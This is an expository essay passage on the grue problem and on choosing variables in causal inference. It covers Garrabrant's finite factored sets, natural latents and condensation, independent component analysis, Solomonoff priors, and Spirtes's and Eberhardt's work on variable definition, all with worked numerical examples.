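Garrabrant was responding to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed how to infer causes from statistics. Pearl's method starts with several variables and their joint probabilities and produces a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of a talk, Garrabrant praises this work highly but says that Pearl is "kind of cheating", because much of the work is hidden in the words "given a collection of variables". Somebody has to decide how to divide the world into variables before Pearl's method can infer causes from their probabilities.

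The choice of variables affects the result. A study of smoking might record the tar in each person's lungs and the size of any tumour. Someone else could record the same facts as the sum and ratio of those two numbers, and get a graph relating the sum to the ratio. The data don't show which pair is right, because each pair determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem has the same gap, because it assumes that agents agree on the parts.

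Garrabrant's remedy is to give no variable a special status. In his interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he called his view "variable non-realism", meaning that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries.

### Factorizations, histories and orthogonality

A variable sorts the possible outcomes into groups, one for each of its values. Garrabrant defines a factorization as a set of non-constant variables, called factors, such that choosing a value for each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. Three yes-or-no variables each sort the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 into two equal groups. They are the first bit, the second bit and whether the bits match. Any two of them form a factorization, which gives three. The complete outcome, treated as one variable with four values, forms a trivial factorization on its own, so four outcomes have four factorizations.

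A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorizations. One is trivial, 840 combine a yes-or-no variable with a four-valued one, and 840 consist of three yes-or-no variables. A set of sixteen outcomes has more than 180 billion. If the number of outcomes is prime, only the trivial factorization exists, because the numbers of values must multiply to the number of outcomes. Renaming the values of a part doesn't change the factorization, since the outcomes are still grouped the same way, but mixing parts produces a different one. Mixing can therefore give many alternative factorizations even in tiny systems.

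The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are the first bit and the second bit, the history of the first bit contains only itself, and the history of "whether the bits match" contains both. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable is before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. A variable can be before another without causing it.

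Garrabrant illustrates these definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule computes each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. His factors are the cells' starting states. A cell's history is a block of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. Two later cells are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. Garrabrant assumed the parts in this example. When David Spivak asked from the audience how he knew that the game had this structure, he answered that he had defined it, since otherwise there would be an "obnoxious number of factorizations" to choose from.

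Garrabrant (2021) links histories to probabilities in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. He proves that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The same holds when we condition on a third variable. Someone who finds two variables independent can therefore suppose they are orthogonal, unless the independence is a coincidence that a slight change in the probabilities would destroy.

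Garrabrant looks for a factorization of a larger set of possibilities, not of the observed outcomes themselves, because the world may contain hidden facts that the outcomes don't record. A model consists of this set, its factorization, and a function that maps each possibility to the outcome it produces. If one model fits, infinitely many do, since one can always add hidden facts that don't affect the outcomes. He accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every model that fits.

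### Inferring an order from two bits

Garrabrant draws a conclusion of this kind from just two bits, X1 and X2. Pearl's method tests whether X1 and X2 are independent, and cannot infer an order between them from either result. Garrabrant also tests whether X1 is independent of D, the exclusive-or of the two bits. If X1 is independent of D and D is not constant, then X1 is before X2.

The proof uses only the definitions. We can compute X1 from X2 and D, so every factor in the history of X1 is in the history of X2 or of D. X1 is orthogonal to D, so their histories share no factors, and the history of X1 must lie inside that of X2. If the histories of X1 and X2 were equal, the history of D would also lie inside that of X1, because we can compute D from X1 and X2. Since the histories of D and X1 share no factors, the history of D would then be empty and D would be constant, contrary to the assumption.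 The history of X2 therefore contains every factor in the history of X1 and at least one more.

If X1 isn't constant either, the same argument with X1 and D swapped shows that D is before X2. Garrabrant reads this as a result about concepts as well as time. X1 and D are primitive, and X2 is derived from them.

### Colour, number and grue

His example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. The symbol is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. The number takes the place of the date of examination in Goodman's riddle. Suppose 70 per cent of symbols are blue, 60 per cent are 0, and colour and number are independent. Then 46 per cent are grue (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4).

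Colour and grueness are not independent. Grueness has 0.995 bits of entropy. Once we know the colour, only the number is uncertain, and it has 0.971 bits. So colour and grueness share about 0.024 bits of information. Number and grueness share 0.995 − 0.881 = 0.114 bits, where 0.881 bits is the entropy of colour. Of the three ways to divide the four outcomes into two yes-or-no variables, only the division into colour and number gives independent parts.

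| Probabilities | Colour and number | Colour and grueness | Number and grueness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% blue, 60% zeros | 0 bits | 0.024 bits | 0.114 bits |
| 50% blue, 60% zeros | 0 bits | 0.029 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% blue, 50% zeros | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the probabilities in the top row, Garrabrant's theorem implies that colour and number are both before grueness. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would reach the same conclusion from the same probabilities, because the argument never uses the names of the variables or anyone's prior division into parts. The natural latent conditions cannot do this, since they depend on the parts. Garrabrant hopes his theory can do for the claim that we can't distinguish blue from grue what Pearl's did for the adage that correlation does not imply causation.

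The inference needs a fair amount of data. At 0.024 bits per symbol, about 410 symbols provide ten bits of evidence, or odds of about a thousand to one, that colour and grueness are dependent.

### When the probabilities are even

In the middle row of the table, colour is fair, and number is independent of colour and also independent of grueness. The theorem implies from the first independence that colour is before grueness, and from the second that grueness is before colour. No model can satisfy both, so the method gives no answer, and the symmetry between green and grue returns. In the bottom row, all three pairs are independent, and nothing distinguishes the three variables from one another.

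Garrabrant acknowledges that his theory has no reasonable way to handle the uniform distribution on four outcomes. The three yes-or-no variables that split the outcomes evenly are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. Histories can't reproduce this pattern, because a variable that shares no factor with either of two others shares none with the pair. He adds that the uniform distribution is likely to come up often in some of the uses he has in mind.

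This failure is unavoidable for a theory that starts by forgetting the parts, as the evenly divided mine showed.

Garrabrant told Filan that both his framework and Pearl's treat a probability of exactly one half or one quarter as a special coincidence, although someone with no reason to favour any possibility over the others would routinely assign such probabilities. They also arise by design, as when we ask whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age. Half of all people are above each median, so the answer about height is independent of whether the two answers match, however height and age are related. The theorem then implies that height is before age, and by the same reasoning that age is before height. In the mine where nine-tenths of the stones are green and people examine half of them before t, colour is independent of the date, and because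 the dates are evenly split, it is also independent of grueness.

Probabilities close to one half, but not equal to it, cause a similar problem in practice. If 51 per cent of the symbols are blue and 60 per cent are 0, number and grueness have only 0.0003 bits of mutual information, and it would take about 36,000 symbols to gather ten bits of evidence that they are not independent.

Garrabrant suggested a repair that he described as formal but wrong as it stood. The model would consist of a factorization and a set of permitted swaps, such as exchanging any two bits of a five-bit string. It would allow only distributions that give swapped outcomes equal probability, so equal probabilities would no longer count as coincidences. He did not expect the theorem linking orthogonality to independence to carry over in the same form. For the uniform distribution on four outcomes, allowing every swap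 would express the symmetry between colour and grueness without removing it.

### Symbols that nobody has seen

People in Garrabrant's example have seen both zeros and ones, but people in Goodman's riddle have seen only emeralds examined before t, which is like having seen only zeros. Suppose 70 per cent of the zeros so far are blue, and 60 per cent of all symbols are zeros. Two people can agree on both figures and still expect different proportions of the ones to be blue.

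| Expectation about the ones | Blue 0 | Green 0 | Blue 1 | Green 1 | Independent variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many are blue as among the zeros | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | colour and number |
| As many are bleen as among the zeros | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.28 | grueness and number |

The zeros have the same probabilities in both rows, so no number of zeros favours either row. Yet Garrabrant's method finds that colour is primitive and grueness is derived when applied to the upper row, and finds the reverse when applied to the lower one. Each person can run the inference correctly and conclude that the predicate they project is the more basic one. Garrabrant told Filan that inferring order from a probability distribution makes the most sense for a trial that one can repeat very many times. Nobody can sample emeralds from after t in advance, so the distribution for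 those emeralds has to come from somebody's expectations.

The method therefore removes the dependence on language, including the dependence that mixing the parts reintroduced, but its results still depend on the predictive distribution. This improves on the natural latent conditions, because two people with the same probabilities but different parts will now agree about which variables are primitive.

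### Rotating two Gaussians

Garrabrant's results are for finite sets. When the parts vary continuously, having several independent descriptions is no longer an unusual coincidence. Let X and Y be independent standard Gaussians, i.e. normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They might be the weight and the hue of an emerald, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Choose any angle θ and define

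U = X cos θ + Y sin θ

V = Y cos θ − X sin θ.

The pair's probability density at a point depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so U and V have the same joint density as X and Y and are also independent standard Gaussians. Four outcomes allow at most three pairs of independent yes-or-no variables, but rotating two Gaussians gives a different independent pair for every angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The probabilities therefore give no reason to prefer weight and hue to "weight plus hue" and "hue minus weight".

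Unequal spreads help only if we forbid renaming. If Y has a standard deviation of 2, rotating by 45 degrees gives variables with a correlation of 0.6, which share 0.32 bits. But if we divide Y by 2 before rotating, which only changes its units, the rotated variables are independent again.

The same trick works for every positive density, because we can apply the Rosenblatt transform to get independent variables, rename each one as a Gaussian, rotate by any angle and rename back.

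### Nonlinear mixtures

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate sources from mixed signals, such as voices recorded by several microphones. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, independence identifies the sources, apart from their order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. For example, let two independent sources be spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their joint distribution fills a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. The rotated variables have 0.44 bits of mutual information, because when one is near its extreme, the other must be near zero. Among all the rotations, only the original pair is independent, apart from swapping the two variables or relabelling their values.

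This result fails if the mixtures can be nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that one can always construct independent components from nonlinear mixtures, but in so many ways that independence alone does not identify the sources. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about "disentangled" representations, in which a neural network is supposed to store each underlying factor of its data separately. Any set of independent continuous factors can be thoroughly mixed in infinitely many ways to give new factors that are also independent and fit the data equally well.

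Later work avoids these results by adding information. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that one can identify hidden concepts if the data come in classes that differ enough from one another, without assuming a particular type of concept or formula for how concepts produce data. When the classes differ enough for only some of the concepts, comparisons between particular classes still give partial guarantees.

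The coloured symbols show why classes help. Suppose one factory prints equal numbers of blue and green symbols, and 60 per cent of its symbols are 0. Number is then independent of colour and also independent of grueness, so we can't use the probabilities to choose between them. A second factory also prints 60 per cent zeros, but 70 per cent of its symbols are blue. There, number and grueness have 0.114 bits of mutual information, so only colour is independent of number in both factories.

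But this argument does not settle what counts as the same colour in the two factories. We can define a variable that equals colour in the first factory and reversed colour in the second, so it groups green in the first with blue in the second. This variable is also independent of number in both factories. To exclude it, we must assume that a given colour produces the same appearance in both, or something equivalent. If we replace the factories with the periods before and after t, this assumption amounts to projecting green.

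Several views of the same source help in a similar way, but someone has to choose the views, as Kleinman and colleagues did when they paired their images.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a related result about language models. In a network trained to predict the next word of a text, the internal representation of the preceding text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts behind that text, provided two conditions hold. First, the possible next words must be diverse enough that a matrix built from the network's vectors for them is invertible. Second, H(z|x), the uncertainty about the concepts z that remains after reading the text x, must be close to zero. The second condition has the same form as the redundancy condition, except that the whole text is a single part. The representation is still a mixture, so a further step has to separate the concepts.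 Garrabrant similarly suggested to Filan that a network's individual neurons might be to its real concepts as grueness is to colour.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing guarantees in this field as largely model-specific. It also asks how the latent structure determines probabilities for unobserved attributes, which is close to Goodman's question if the attribute is "examined after t". A model-specific answer depends on what the model's designer assumed about those attributes.

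### Independent parts have nothing in common

Even where the probabilities identify independent parts, these are the wrong parts for finding natural latents. If the parts are independent, a constant mediates between them exactly. By the mediator theorem, every variable computable from each part alone is then constant too. So a rule that prefers independent parts always selects a description whose only exact natural latent is a constant.

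Suppose two bits, X1 and X2, agree 90 per cent of the time, and D records whether they differ. A rule that requires independent parts rejects the description in terms of X1 and X2. It allows both X1 with D and X2 with D, and cannot choose between them because each bit is 0 half the time. The tie disappears if X1 is 0 in 60 per cent of cases, D remains independent of X1, and the bits still differ 10 per cent of the time. X2 and D then share 0.01 bits of information and X1 and X2 share 0.51, so only X1 and D are independent. Garrabrant's theorem therefore implies that X1 and D are primitive and X2 is derived.

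Let X1 and X2 be the colours of an early and a late emerald, and let D be whether they differ. The late emerald's colour is then a derived variable, built from X1 and D. This is plausible as a claim about time, since the late emerald comes later, but awkward as a claim about concepts. X2 is the exclusive-or of X1 and D, just as grueness is the exclusive-or of colour and number, so the argument that demotes grueness also demotes the late emerald's colour, which is what Goodman wanted to predict.

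Garrabrant's theory allows a compromise, because it distinguishes the factors from the variables built out of them. Suppose the factors are the common colour of a mine and a separate random error for each stone. The stones' colours are then derived variables that share a factor, and we can use them as parts. If Λ is an exact natural latent over two parts, we can compute it from each of them, so its history lies inside both of their histories. Λ therefore depends only on factors the two parts share, which is a helpful way to think about redundancy.

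But the factors don't determine which derived variables to use as parts. We would need another rule that allows the colours of separate stones and excludes pairs such as a stone's grueness and its full record.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues developed the theory further in *Factored space models* (2024). In their framework, the observations can be raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and the variables of interest can be any functions of the data, such as the positions of objects.

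Garrabrant and colleagues' models suit natural latents better than causal graphs do. Suppose that X is a list of many measurements, Y is their average, and Z is a noisy copy of Y. Once we know Y, X gives no further information about Z, and once we know X, Y gives none either, because X determines Y. Yet X and Y together do give information about Z. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no causal graph represents exactly these facts, but their models can. An exact natural latent is a function of each of its parts, just as Y is a function of X.

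The theory still doesn't determine the factors. Its main theorem starts from a factored space and establishes which variables are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. In the single-factor model, all nonconstant variables have the same history, so no two of them are orthogonal. One can instead require a model whose orthogonal variables are exactly the independent ones, but they define such a model relative to a particular family of variables, which someone has to supply.

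Coincidences also remain a problem. If two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether they match, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the first result and whether the coins match share about 0.0003 bits of information. (The paper's version of this example biases the first coin, which would leave this independence intact.) The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases, and the theory treats only this kind of independence as structural.

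### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who worked on factored space models with Garrabrant, published a theory of concepts called condensation in 2025. It starts from a list of "given variables", such as X1, X2 and X3. A model can have a separate latent for each group of given variables, and that latent contributes to every variable in the group and to no others. The latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it.

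For any set of given variables, we add up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them. Each latent contributes to some group of given variables, and we count only the entropy it has left once we know the latents that contribute to larger groups containing that one. The total can't be lower than the set's joint entropy, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set. Suppose the given variables are two parts, each consisting of a shared fair bit and a private one. If we make the shared bit a latent for both parts and each private bit a latent for its own part, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits for either part alone and 3 bits for both together. These totals equal the entropies, so this condensation is perfect.

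*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that in a perfect condensation, one can work out each latent from any one of the given variables it contributes to, which is the redundancy condition. An approximate natural latent yields an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Two people with perfect condensations of the same given variables also agree about their concepts, in the sense that each latent, combined with those for larger groups, is a function of the matching combination in the other person's model. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. The version for imperfect condensations, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, limits how far two models can differ.

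All of this holds for fixed given variables, and different choices of those variables can each have a perfect condensation. For the two stones that always match, the common colour is a perfect condensation of X1 and X2. If the given variables are instead X1 and D, a latent that contributes only to X1 is a perfect condensation, and there is no shared concept.

Choosing the given variables by how well they condense again favours independent parts. Take the bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, with X1 as a latent for both bits and D as a latent for X2 alone. Describing X2 then takes 1.469 bits, although its entropy is only 1 bit. Without the shared latent, describing the pair takes 2 bits instead of 1.469. No choice of latents makes the condensation of X1 and X2 perfect, because every combination of values is possible. If X1 and D are the given variables, a separate latent for each makes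 the condensation perfect. For any system, treating the complete outcome as a single given variable also allows perfect condensation.

*Condensation and Relevance* acknowledges that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that two agents' given variables correspond, and uses this to derive that their more abstract concepts agree. It gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of variables that agents might already agree on.

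## The reply that space, sensors or short descriptions fix the parts

Condensation and natural latents both start from variables that somebody has to supply, and the probabilities alone don't single those variables out. One could try to justify the choice by where things are, by the instruments that record them, or by the language that describes them most briefly. Each of these excludes some absurd parts, but it is harder to exclude the parts that suit a grue speaker without siding with the green speaker from the start.

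### Information that lasts over a distance

In Wentworth's account of abstraction, most details of a thing matter only to its immediate surroundings, and most human concepts summarise the few details that matter far away. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the route through Los Angeles while knowing almost nothing about the streets of San Francisco.

His Telephone Theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M0 be the original message, and M1, M2 and so on the later versions. Each version depends only on the one before it, so the information that Mn carries about M0 can fall as n grows but never rise. Suppose the message is one fair bit and each player gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time. The information is 0.92 bits after one player, 0.56 after ten and 0.013 after a hundred.

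The information can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Once it stops falling, neighbouring messages carry the same information about M0. This is the weak form of redundancy, with M0 as the latent, so some variable must be computable from either of two neighbouring messages. Only features that neighbouring messages always share, such as message length, therefore survive a long chain. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) called this result his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction over the previous year and a half.

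The players can also be layers of air around a hot toaster, or successive snapshots of a gas, which pass on its energy, volume and number of molecules. The common variable may appear only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. No single string keeps the original length exactly, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. It settles on a value that typically differs from the original length by about as much as a single cut does.

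Separating the parts in time makes many redescriptions harmless. If the parts are two complete snapshots, any one-to-one redescription within a snapshot only renames that part's values, even if it mixes every molecule with every other. The list of changes that ruined the hundred noisy copies would do no harm here, as long as each snapshot had its own list. So people who agree on where to divide early from late can describe each snapshot in completely different terms without affecting whether the conditions hold.

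The theorem allows the common variable to take a different form in each layer. It must, because the air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, yet one can still work out the toaster's temperature from the air's. But suppose players pass a coloured card down a line, each copying the last player's colour, except that player 1,000 passes on the opposite colour. The common variable then groups green cards before player 1,000 with blue cards afterwards, and the theorem still holds. So the theorem, like the natural latent conditions, does not separate green from grue.

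### Mixtures of regions

If the parts must be separated in space or time, as Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them, we can't use a stone's grueness and its full record as the two parts, because both describe the same stone. The parts built from a rare flaw fail for the same reason. The requirement also excludes D, which records whether an early and a late stone differ, because D depends on both stones.

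A person who takes X1 and D as basic could object to the last of these exclusions, because for her the late stone's colour is the variable that depends on two things. She can also point to a place where D is. A shop assistant who holds a sample of old cloth against a new roll, and notes only whether they match, can do the same. If we answer that D really concerns two places, we are using our own list of places to reject hers.

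Local dynamics offer a way round this. In the Telephone Theorem, two variables are far apart if many layers of other variables separate them, whatever their distance in metres. The layers depend on which variables directly influence which, so one could prefer the description that gives each variable the fewest direct influences.

Suppose a hundred cells in a row each hold 0 or 1. At each step, every cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, except that the two end cells never change. Each cell's next value depends on at most three cells. If we replace each of the first fifty cells with a record of whether it differs from the cell fifty places further on, the next value of each record usually depends on six variables, three of them far away. Folding the row in half would bring the distant cells close, but the record's next value would still depend on six variables.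 Counting influences therefore rules out this mixture without using ordinary distance.

It doesn't exclude the list of changes. Let Y1 be the first cell, and let each later Yi be 1 if cell i differs from the one before it and 0 otherwise. Cell i flips exactly when it differs from both its neighbours, which means that Yi and Yi+1 are both 1. Away from the ends, the next value of Yi is therefore the exclusive-or of Yi, Yi−1Yi and YiYi+1. It depends on three variables, as before, so the dynamics are equally local in both descriptions. But if the row starts as the hundred noisy copies, the two descriptions still have different natural latents.

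Locality therefore limits how far apart the ingredients of a mixture can be, but neighbours can still mix. Wentworth also showed that the choice of layers matters less than it might. The kind of latent he proposed for tiny mixtures, built by redrawing each variable, contains the long-distance information for every way of cutting the system into layers. But the variables to redraw must still be chosen beforehand.

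### Agents with the same sensors

Agents who receive the same separate observations have the same parts by construction. Suppose Alice and Bob both watch the feeds from two cameras, one filming early stones and the other late ones. If either of them changes one feed on its own without losing information, such as by compressing it or labelling it in terms of grue and bleen, this only renames the values of that part. The translation theorem therefore applies if its other two assumptions hold. Wentworth and Lorell don't require the agents to share everything they observe, so Alice may also have a thermometer that Bob doesn't know about.

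Sharing sensors gives Alice and Bob a guarantee about each other's concepts, but no reason to think that the two feeds are the right parts. The second camera could be replaced with an instrument that compares each late stone with a sample of the early one and reports only whether they differ. Alice and Bob would still share their sensors, so the theorem would still apply, but for stones that always match they would now agree that only a constant is natural. Such instruments are ordinary. A differential thermometer measures the difference between two temperatures, and much of the signal leaving the human eye encodes contrast between neighbouring patches.

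Sensors can also add latents of their own. If the parts are one camera's footage on two different days and the lens is cracked, the crack appears in both. Any natural latent then includes the crack along with whatever is constant about the stones, and Alice and Bob can translate "crack" perfectly.

Few real agents share sensors in this strict sense. Two people in a room see it from different angles, so they have to work out a common set of objects from different images. Because people want to communicate, they have a strong incentive to think of the world in ways that others can follow. The shared parts may therefore be partly a result of successful communication, in which case they can't fully explain it. Two noisy sets of sensors can still be enough if both measure the same thing many times, as in the example of the hundred copies, but that example assumed a known joint distribution over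 all the readings.

### The length of the shortest description

Another proposal is to use whichever parts allow the shortest description of the world. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print x and stop. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but printing a typical record of a thousand coin flips takes a program about as long as the record itself. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using these lengths for prediction, giving each hypothesis a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its program.

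The measure depends on the computer. If machine A can simulate machine B with a program of c bits, then for every x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The constant c doesn't depend on x, so for a very long x the choice of machine hardly affects the result.

Description length excludes almost all mixtures. There are (2¹⁰⁰)! one-to-one rearrangements of the outcomes of a hundred bits, and a typical one takes about 10³² bits to specify. This is a good reason not to count typical rearrangements, and the robustness argument did not provide one. But the redescriptions that cause trouble can be stated briefly, such as "record the first bit and then each change" and "swap green and blue from t onwards".

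Suppose t falls at about the millionth stone, which takes 20 bits to specify, and the instruction to switch colours takes another 10. On a machine with green and blue built in, "all emeralds are grue" is 30 bits longer than "all emeralds are green", so Solomonoff's prior favours green by about a billion to one. On a machine with grue and bleen built in, "all emeralds are green" needs the switch instead, so the prior favours grue by about a billion to one. The inequality still holds, with c of about 30. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits, so green's 30-bit advantage over grue is well within the difference the inequality allows.

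Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence on a machine as a well-known problem with the method. A common response is that priors based on different machines converge in their predictions as data accumulate. Here they do so only after t, because green stones seen before t don't change the odds between green and grue. If 5 per cent of stones have the wrong colour under either hypothesis, each green stone seen after t multiplies the odds in favour of green by 19. After eight of them, the person with the grue machine favours green by about 16 to 1.

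Choosing the simplest machine doesn't help, because each machine can simulate the other by adding the same switch, so neither is simpler until we pick a third machine to compare them on. The philosopher Pruss (2026) describes a related difficulty in science, where the best language for setting priors would divide nature correctly, but we haven't discovered it yet. He doesn't regard the difficulty as merely practical, and he thinks it remains even if we say that the priors are those we ought to have, whether or not we can have them. He notes that much of the point of a scientific revolution is to create a language in which the world has a simpler description.

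### Natural latents without probabilities

Wentworth and Lorell have a version of natural latents that uses description lengths in place of entropies. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* introduces it with a story about a customer and a bartender who both reason by Solomonoff's method. The customer, who is in a foreign country, points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. The puzzle is how they agree on what counts as that kind of drink.

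The parts are now strings of symbols, such as records of the drinks on two tables, and Λ is a string too. Mediation requires that, given Λ, the shortest program that prints both strings is about as long as the shortest programs for each string added together. Redundancy requires that a short program can print Λ from any one of the strings. The proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable still works, because the derivation of the bound ε_med + 2ε_red used the chain rule for entropy, and description length obeys the same rule up to logarithmic terms. With many strings the conditions are hard to meet, because anything two strings share must also be present in all the others. For example, if only two of twenty photographs of a drink show the same chipped glass, there is no exact natural latent.

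This version doesn't need agreed probabilities, because the strings are given, but it still relies on an agreed division into parts. For the two matching trays of a thousand stones, with colours in no particular order, either tray's record is a natural latent of about 1,000 bits. If we replace the second record with a list of its differences from the first, the natural latent is almost empty, much like Bob's.

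Renaming also affects the algorithmic conditions more than the original ones. Suppose we fix an arbitrary string of a thousand bits and swap green and blue for each late stone whose place in the string holds a 1. This is a one-to-one change to one part, so it changes nothing in the probabilistic version. In the algorithmic version, no short program connects the two records any longer, and about 1,000 bits of shared information disappear, unless the machine has the string built in. Complicated renamings therefore count against a latent, which seems right. But grue adds only 30 bits, and so small a difference is easy to hide in a constant.

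The constant also weakens the guarantee for small concepts. Two agents with different machines can translate each other's latents up to some number of extra bits. Thirty extra bits matter little if the latent is a whole tray of colours, but if it is one mine's common colour, which is a single bit, the allowed error is larger than the latent itself and the guarantee is empty.

### Two particles, two descriptions

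So far the redescriptions have changed how one describes a system's probabilities. Causes might be harder to redescribe, and Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks what happens to them when someone changes the variables. He works with a system of two particles on a line, with positions p1 and p2. Across the population of such pairs, the positions are independent, each normally distributed with variance 1, and each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. Spirtes then defines

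S = 2p1 + p2

R = p1 + 2p2.

S and R together determine the positions. They also keep their values unless something changes them, so the laws have the same form in both descriptions. But S and R have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.74 bits of information. Neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause, because S and R are another description of the positions, not effects of them. This violates a standard assumption of causal inference, that variables with no causal connection are independent.

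Actions translate too, but an action on one variable becomes an action on two. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so S is 7 and R is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes S to 3 and R to 6. Changing S to 4 and leaving R alone moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. Each speaker can object that the other's simple action changes two things at once, just as green and grue speakers can each object to the other's definitions.

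Spirtes then points out that the two positions belong to regions of space that don't overlap, while S belongs to neither region. Changing S without changing R requires moving both particles at the same moment by matching amounts, and doing this reliably would take a signal faster than light. For two distant particles, this is a good reason to think that the positions are the right variables.

Spirtes doesn't think this argument covers most causal inference. Predictions about an action don't require anyone to perform it deliberately or reliably, and people who pass a law or prescribe a drug rarely know which variable they are acting on. A drug might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between its harmful and protective kinds. In many sciences, the variables also don't occupy separate regions. Inflation and GDP both describe a country, and IQ and personality both describe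 a person. Likewise, a stone's colour and its grueness are properties of the same stone.

### Choosing the simpler equations

The "wrong" variables usually make a causal system look more complicated. In another of Spirtes's examples, a causes b, with b equal to three times a plus an error. If the system is rewritten in terms of 2a + b and a + 2b, each variable influences the other and the errors are correlated. Spirtes knew of no method proven to recover graphs with both feedback and correlated errors from data, even with unlimited samples, although several methods recover the original graph. One could therefore choose the variables that give the simplest graph.

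*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of the others plus an error. If B is the matrix of weights and T is any invertible matrix that mixes the variables, the mixed variables obey equations of the same kind, with weight matrix TBT⁻¹. Eberhardt notes that this matrix has the same eigenvalues as B, so if the original system settles into an equilibrium, the mixed one does too.

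Simplicity helps in only some of these cases. Spirtes points out that in linear systems with normally distributed errors, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the independence assumption, which is the rotation problem again. When the errors are not normal, independent components can help, and *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) uses them to detect ill-defined variables that would otherwise mislead a causal search.

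Simplicity can also favour variables that have no single location. When a weak spring joins two identical pendulums, the equation for each one contains the positions of both. The sum and the difference of their positions swing independently, each at its own steady rate, so the equations are simplest when written in terms of those two variables. The appeal to space favours the two pendulums instead. Physicists use both descriptions, depending on whether they want to predict the motion or push one pendulum.

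### What interventions can settle

Before experiments can offer a firmer test, someone has to say which actions count as interventions on which variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar sets B to 5, finds that A has changed too, and asks whether she was wrong. She replies that he must have interfered with A as well and should try again, and she accepts his experiment only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are counted this way, every model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment.

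Jørgensen and colleagues analyse five ways of counting interventions that avoid the circle, and each requires somebody to decide in advance what qualifies. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) similarly argues that preferring one of several equivalent sets of equations rests on an implicit idea of which changes are more elementary. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* ties the choice of variables partly to the effect that a researcher wants to measure. An abstract listed on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page also describes a concrete case of Eberhardt's in which the causal structure remains uncertain even after every possible experiment.

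A single variable sometimes doesn't determine what an intervention on it would be. Spirtes gives an example with two independent bits, X1 and X2, in which a researcher records only D, which is whether the two bits differ. Someone can change D by flipping either X1 or X2. Nothing in D favours either action, and a randomized experiment on D would not reveal the ambiguity.

Colour and grueness are easier to distinguish, because Jackson's rule for projecting from a sample suggests an action that affects them differently. If someone postpones a green stone's first examination until after t, we expect the stone to stay green but stop being grue. Postponement changes one variable if we describe the stone by its colour and date of first examination, but both if we describe it by its grueness and that date. To change the date without changing the grueness, we would have to postpone the examination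 and paint the stone blue.

A person who projects grue can hold that a stone's grueness, not its colour, stays fixed when its examination moves from before t to after t. To test this, we would have to keep a stone unexamined until after t and then look at it. We can do the same with any date that has already passed, and stones that people held back until after last New Year have presumably come out green. But those examinations all took place before t, so the grue hypothesis also predicts that the stones would be green.
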